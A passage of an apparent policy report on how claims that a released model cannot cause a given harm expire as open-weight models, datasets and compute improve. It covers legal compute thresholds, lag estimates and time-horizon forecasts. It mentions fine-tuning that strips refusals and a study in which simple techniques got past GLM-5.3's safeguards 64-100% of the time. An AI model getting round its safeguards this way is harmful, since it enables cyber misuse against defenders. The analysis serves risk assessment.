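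The Bureau used the same reasoning when it set the floor at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, writing that controls on smaller models would be ineffective because those models were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources. The exemption for models behind the best open one went further, because the open model could be American. Published weights also easily meet the condition about quantity, since one copy can supply everyone, while a foreign factory can make only a limited number of machine tools.

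The Bureau let published weights circulate freely but used the same rule to restrict exports of advanced chips, partly to keep other countries from training their own frontier models.

Companies did not have to comply with the rule until 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, arguing that the rule would stifle American innovation and burden companies. The threshold based on open models was therefore never tested in practice, and Fennick's result under it is hypothetical.

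### The answers for Fennick

The table compares three versions of Fennick's project. In each, it spends 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations on the fine-tuning itself.

| | Public data, original compute known | Public data, original compute unknown | Private synthetic data, original compute known |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | A frontier model, but unclear whether Fennick is a frontier developer | The same, but Fennick can't check the total | The same as with public data |
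| EU guidelines | Fennick is not the provider (10%) | Fennick is the provider (above 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>) | Fennick is the provider (about 43%) |
| 2025 diffusion rule, if it had applied | No license needed | No license needed | No license needed |

The starting model's compute has a different role in each row. California and New York add it to Fennick's own compute, which pushes the model over the threshold. The EU mainly compares Fennick's contribution against it, so the same work is less likely to count if the starting model is larger. Under the diffusion rule, Fennick could have ignored it because the weights were public.

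None of these rules requires anyone to measure how the fine-tuning changed the model. If Fennick had used a thousandth of the original compute, its model would have stayed below 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and under the usual one-third test Fennick would not have become the EU provider. The fine-tuning could still have removed the model's refusals or taught it a dangerous skill, so Fennick's evaluators can't use its legal status as evidence for an inability claim.

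## Revising the claim as public resources improve

If a rival published a much better open-weight model tomorrow, an inability claim about Fennick's model could become false that day. Most of these legal rules would still treat the firm the same way, because the number of operations that went into its model is fixed.

The rival's model might supply a skill that Fennick's lacks, or do the whole dangerous task alone. A new dataset or agent program can have the same effect. Cheaper computing can also make a claim false by bringing a procedure within the claim's budget. Suppose the only procedure that works costs $100,000 in computing and the claim assumes a budget of $30,000. If the price of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold per year, the procedure will fit the budget in six to nine months.

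A better open-weight model may contain little that is new. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, about two months after GLM-5.2. The security analysis *GLM-5.3* (noze, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the new model used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". Anyone who had blamed the base model for the failures that GLM-5.3 no longer made would have been wrong.

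### Claims about a past date and claims about the present

The claim "With the public resources of 1 December 2026, nobody with $30,000 can do *X* using this model" will still be true in 2030 if it was true at the start, but attackers will no longer be limited to those resources. Without its opening phrase, the claim applies to whatever day someone reads it, and it becomes false when the first procedure for doing *X* with the model within that budget appears.

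CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model "when it was released". That claim is as true now as it was in June, but without the last four words it would have been false by September. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI made the same judgment about GLM-5.3 that month.

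Evaluators can only test with the public resources that exist on the day of the test, so their results support a claim about that day. Someone deciding whether to keep a model on the market next spring also needs a forecast of what public resources will exist by then. Since nobody can recall released weights, that forecast should nearly always be for growth.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

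The best closed models are the clearest guide to what people will soon be able to download. Estimates of the open-weight lag, the time it takes open-weight models to match the best closed ones, range from about three months to nearly a year.

The estimate of about three months comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first publicly available closed model that had scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

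The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, which combines results on cybersecurity tests into one score. The top open-weight model in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, whose score matched that of the best closed models six to seven months earlier.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and on several simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On one network, which takes 32 steps and would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. It kept pace with a newer closed model up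 to step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks, and it can't tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep following a long plan.

| Source and date | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
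| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated cyberattacks | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Judging furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |

Barry's and Raschka's figures differ partly because they cover different subjects. Epoch AI used similar methods to estimate the lag in general ability in May and in cybersecurity in October, and the cybersecurity lag was two to three months longer. Barry and Raschka also describe different models. Moonshot had not yet published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro when Barry's estimate came out, so the cybersecurity lag may have changed since.

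The lag also depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Fable 5.1 when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although neither model had changed. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, and then it drops. The lag at release, which is shorter, is the better guide to how soon a new ability could become public.

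Lags tend to be longer on private tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months on those with public data and eight to ten months on those with private data. One likely reason is that developers can train for tests they have seen. If so, the short lags in the table partly reflect such training.

All these figures depend on which closed models count. Raschka leaves out unreleased models and notes that they may have reached the same scores earlier. Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Fasano and colleagues describe as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. They found similarly strong abilities in GLM-5.3 about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A lag counted from the day a laboratory first has an ability would be longer,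 but outsiders rarely know that day.

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. In cybersecurity it seems to have narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured through most of 2025, but Epoch AI's general estimate rose slightly. Extending such trends is risky. In June 2026, Dborin, in *Prediction*, showed that a trend line on one index would bring the lag to zero on 3 December 2026, while the average over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On that date, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index. A constant lag is the safer assumption for a forecast, with a shorter one as a check.

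### Estimating when a claim will expire

Estimating the expiry date also requires a rate of progress. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

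Suppose the best open-weight models can complete 4-hour tasks, and the harm in the claim requires a 16-hour task. If *D* is the doubling time and *H* the time horizon, the time left is

$$T = D \times \log_2\frac{H_{\text{needed}}}{H_{\text{now}}} = 3.6 \times \log_2\frac{16}{4} = 7.2 \text{ months}$$

Once open-weight models can do the task without help, the claim is false for every other model as well. Someone who combines an open-weight model with the model in the claim may be able to do the task before then.

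METR's trend describes the most capable models, which are closed. The calculation assumes above all that open-weight models improve at the same rate, as they would if they stayed a constant number of months behind. It also assumes that the harmful task resembles METR's software tasks and that the claim's standard is success in half of all attempts. If one success in 20 attempts is enough, the claim expires earlier.

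If the 4 hours describe the best closed model instead, the lag has to be added to the time open-weight models take to reach 16 hours. The table also includes a doubling time of seven months, which METR (2026) gives for 2019 to 2025.

| Doubling time | Open-weight models are at 4 hours now | Closed models are at 4 hours, lag of 3 months | Closed models are at 4 hours, lag of 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
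| 3.6 months | 7.2 months | 10.2 months | 13.7 months |
| 7 months | 14 months | 17 months | 20.5 months |

The slower rate roughly doubles the time until closed models can do the task, and the longer lag adds three and a half months in both rows. For a long cyberattack, the last column fits the evidence best because both AISI and Epoch AI found the longer lag there.

The doubling time is the sturdier of METR's numbers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long humans take and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. That changes the 7.2 months to between 6.5 and 7.9. The horizons themselves were much less certain. An error as large as the typical difference between one person's speed and another's would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction,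 or 1.2 doublings:

$$3.6 \times \log_2 2.3 \approx 4.3 \text{ months}$$

The claim might therefore expire in 2.9 months or in 11.5. The error would cancel if it affected the 4-hour and 16-hour figures equally, but the 4-hour figure comes from timed tasks and the 16-hour figure is usually an expert's guess.

Few people have been timed on tasks this long. METR's January 2026 version has measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimates for the rest. But the range from 4 to 16 hours avoids a known distortion. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, so doublings in that range carry little information. Outside that range, each doubling of human time adds a roughly equal amount of difficulty.

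Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such extrapolations greatly overstate what AI does in real work. At an 80% success rate, horizons projected from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's. If the harmful task were equally messy, a factor of 33 would add five doublings, or about 18 months. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly than projected. This objection is strong for plans that involve many people, unclear goals and laboratory work, but weaker for writing a computer exploit, which either works or fails, much like a benchmark task.

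The 4-hour figure is only an example, and recent measurements leave less margin. Kinniment and colleagues report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, those models would have passed 16 hours about 2.7 months earlier. Open-weight models would then reach 16 hours within two weeks if they lag by three months, or in just under four months if they lag by six and a half. These dates are probably too early for most harms, since 27 hours is the best result on tasks that suit AI well. Even so, a developer whose claim depends on a 16-hour software task should be retesting now.

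A developer who has to print a single expiry date should choose an early one, because an extra round of tests does less harm than people relying on a claim that is no longer true. The first example had a central estimate of 7.2 months and a low estimate of 2.9 months, so a claim dated 1 December 2026 should expire at the end of February 2027, even though it will probably still be true then.

### Events that reopen the claim

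Public resources improve in jumps, so a date alone is not enough. In their framework for Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, Tse and colleagues want developers to retest the affected parts of a model whenever there is a material change in training data, post-training methods, architecture, tool use and agent abilities, or how the model is released. They also want periodic reviews of whether accumulated progress calls for a different threshold.

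Their five triggers concern changes that a developer makes to its own model. An inability claim can become false even if none of these changes occurs, so each trigger needs a counterpart for changes in public resources.

| What the developer might change | What someone else might do |
|---|---|
| Training data | Publish a dataset with the material that the developer left out, or close relatives of it |
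| Post-training methods | Publish a fine-tuned version or a training recipe that improves the relevant skill |
| Architecture | Release an open-weight model that beats the strongest one in the last test |
| Tools and agent abilities | Release an agent program that does clearly better on similar tasks |
| Way of releasing the model | Publish or steal the weights of a model that had been closed |

The list should also include a fall in prices that brings a known procedure within the budget, and a public demonstration that a combination of resources works. For example, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 and newly published security fixes to produce attacks on Firefox.

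Each trigger needs a number or a name, because a developer can always put off acting on one as vague as "significant progress in open-weight models". For the 16-hour task, the developer could reopen the claim when any open-weight model reaches a time horizon of 8 hours. That is one doubling short of 16 hours and gives about 3.6 months' warning if the measurements are right.

OpenAI says it records conditions under which a justification may fail. This is a good habit, especially for inability claims, since the evaluators know best which missing dataset or weak tool made the model fail. If the model failed the archive test because no public model could read one style of handwriting, the evaluators should record that, so that the claim is reopened automatically when such a model is released. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case asked for this kind of information and could not find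 it.

A named person should watch for these events, with the budget to order new tests and the authority to suspend the claim while they run. Preferably, this person should not gain from the model's sales. Much of the monitoring is reading what others publish, including CAISI's and AISI's assessments, Epoch AI's lag estimates and listings on model-hosting sites. Tse and colleagues add less direct signals, such as abuse of comparable closed models and modified versions of open-weight models that people post online.

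Some events that call for revising a claim are announced in advance. Kimi K3.1 Pro became available through Moonshot's paid service on 23 October 2026, and *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that the company had promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Developers of other models therefore had twelve days to pay to test their own models together with Kimi before anyone could download it, though they could not yet fine-tune it. Twelve days is too short to assemble a team and design tasks, so evaluators should keep the tasks, software and settings from the earlier evaluation ready to run again.

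A finished claim might read: "As of 1 December 2026, nobody with $30,000 and the public resources listed below can do *X* with this model in half of all attempts. This claim expires on 28 February 2027 or when an open-weight model reaches a time horizon of 8 hours, whichever comes first. The head of evaluations is responsible for reopening it." When the claim expires, the developer has to stop using it to justify decisions until new tests are done, but doesn't have to conclude that the model is dangerous.

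### What a developer can do after release

If the new tests show that the claim has become false, a company that hosts a closed model can add filters, disable the tools that made the difference, restrict the model to vetted customers or withdraw it. These measures don't affect attackers who can do the whole task with open-weight models, but they do stop those who also need the company's model.

The developer of an open-weight model has far fewer options. It can publish a corrected claim, warn the people who would have to defend against the attack, and withhold the next version. It can also release a safer version, but nobody has to install it. Tse and colleagues conclude that if a released model poses an unacceptable risk, the response has to shift to the wider ecosystem. Hosting platforms can check who downloads a model and monitor its use, but people often upload modified copies without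 the original's restrictions.

A time-limited inability claim is weak support for publishing weights, because the claim may hold for seven months while the weights will remain available for much longer. A developer could argue that by the time the claim fails, other open-weight models will have the same capability and its own will add little risk, but that claim about marginal risk needs its own evidence.

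Releasing a model in stages helps because the irreversible step, publishing the weights, comes last. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example. Z.ai first gave the model to vetted security partners, then sold access, and published the weights only after its safety evaluations. Fasano and colleagues are more critical of the outcome, because simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in their simulated tests. Z.ai helped write the favorable account, and its competitor Anthropic helped write the critical one, but only the critical one includes a measurement of the safeguards. The delay gave defenders time to prepare but did not make the published model hard to misuse.

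Defenders can also use the lag. In the months when only selected organizations had Mythos Preview, they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A developer that expects its claim to stop being true can warn the people responsible for the likely targets months in advance.

### What could slow the decline

Developers might stop publishing their best weights. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that economics matters more than ability to the long-term path of open models, because further investment depends on revenue. Closed labs may also pull ahead by training on feedback from their own users.

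Raschka's figures allow a rough estimate of what would happen if only the Chinese developers stopped releasing open-weight models. Attackers could still use Kimi K3.1 Pro. American open-weight models, if they stayed 177 days behind, would need another 84 days to reach Kimi's level. The best public model would therefore not improve for nearly three months, and would then improve at its old pace with a lag of about six months instead of three. An inability claim that depended on the best public model would hold for about three months longer.

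If everyone stopped releasing open-weight models, the time horizon of new releases would no longer determine when a claim expires. Claims would still expire, because people would keep fine-tuning the weights they had, and GLM-5.3 shows how much post-training can add to an old base model. Datasets and agent programs would also improve, and computing would get cheaper.

Better defenses, by contrast, make the task harder. If new security measures turn a 16-hour attack into a 32-hour one, the claim stays true for one more doubling, or 3.6 months. To keep it true indefinitely this way, defenders would have to double the attacker's work every 3.6 months on the computers people use, many of which run old software. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so attacks on well-protected companies may already be harder than its results suggest.

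Some defenses don't depend on how long a task takes. Tse and colleagues mention mandatory checks by companies that make DNA to order. A model that can plan for 32 hours instead of 16 is no closer to obtaining a sequence that every supplier refuses to make, unless it also finds a way to disguise the order. An inability claim that depends on such a defense needs other triggers for revision, such as a supplier dropping its checks or a cheap machine that lets people make the DNA themselves.
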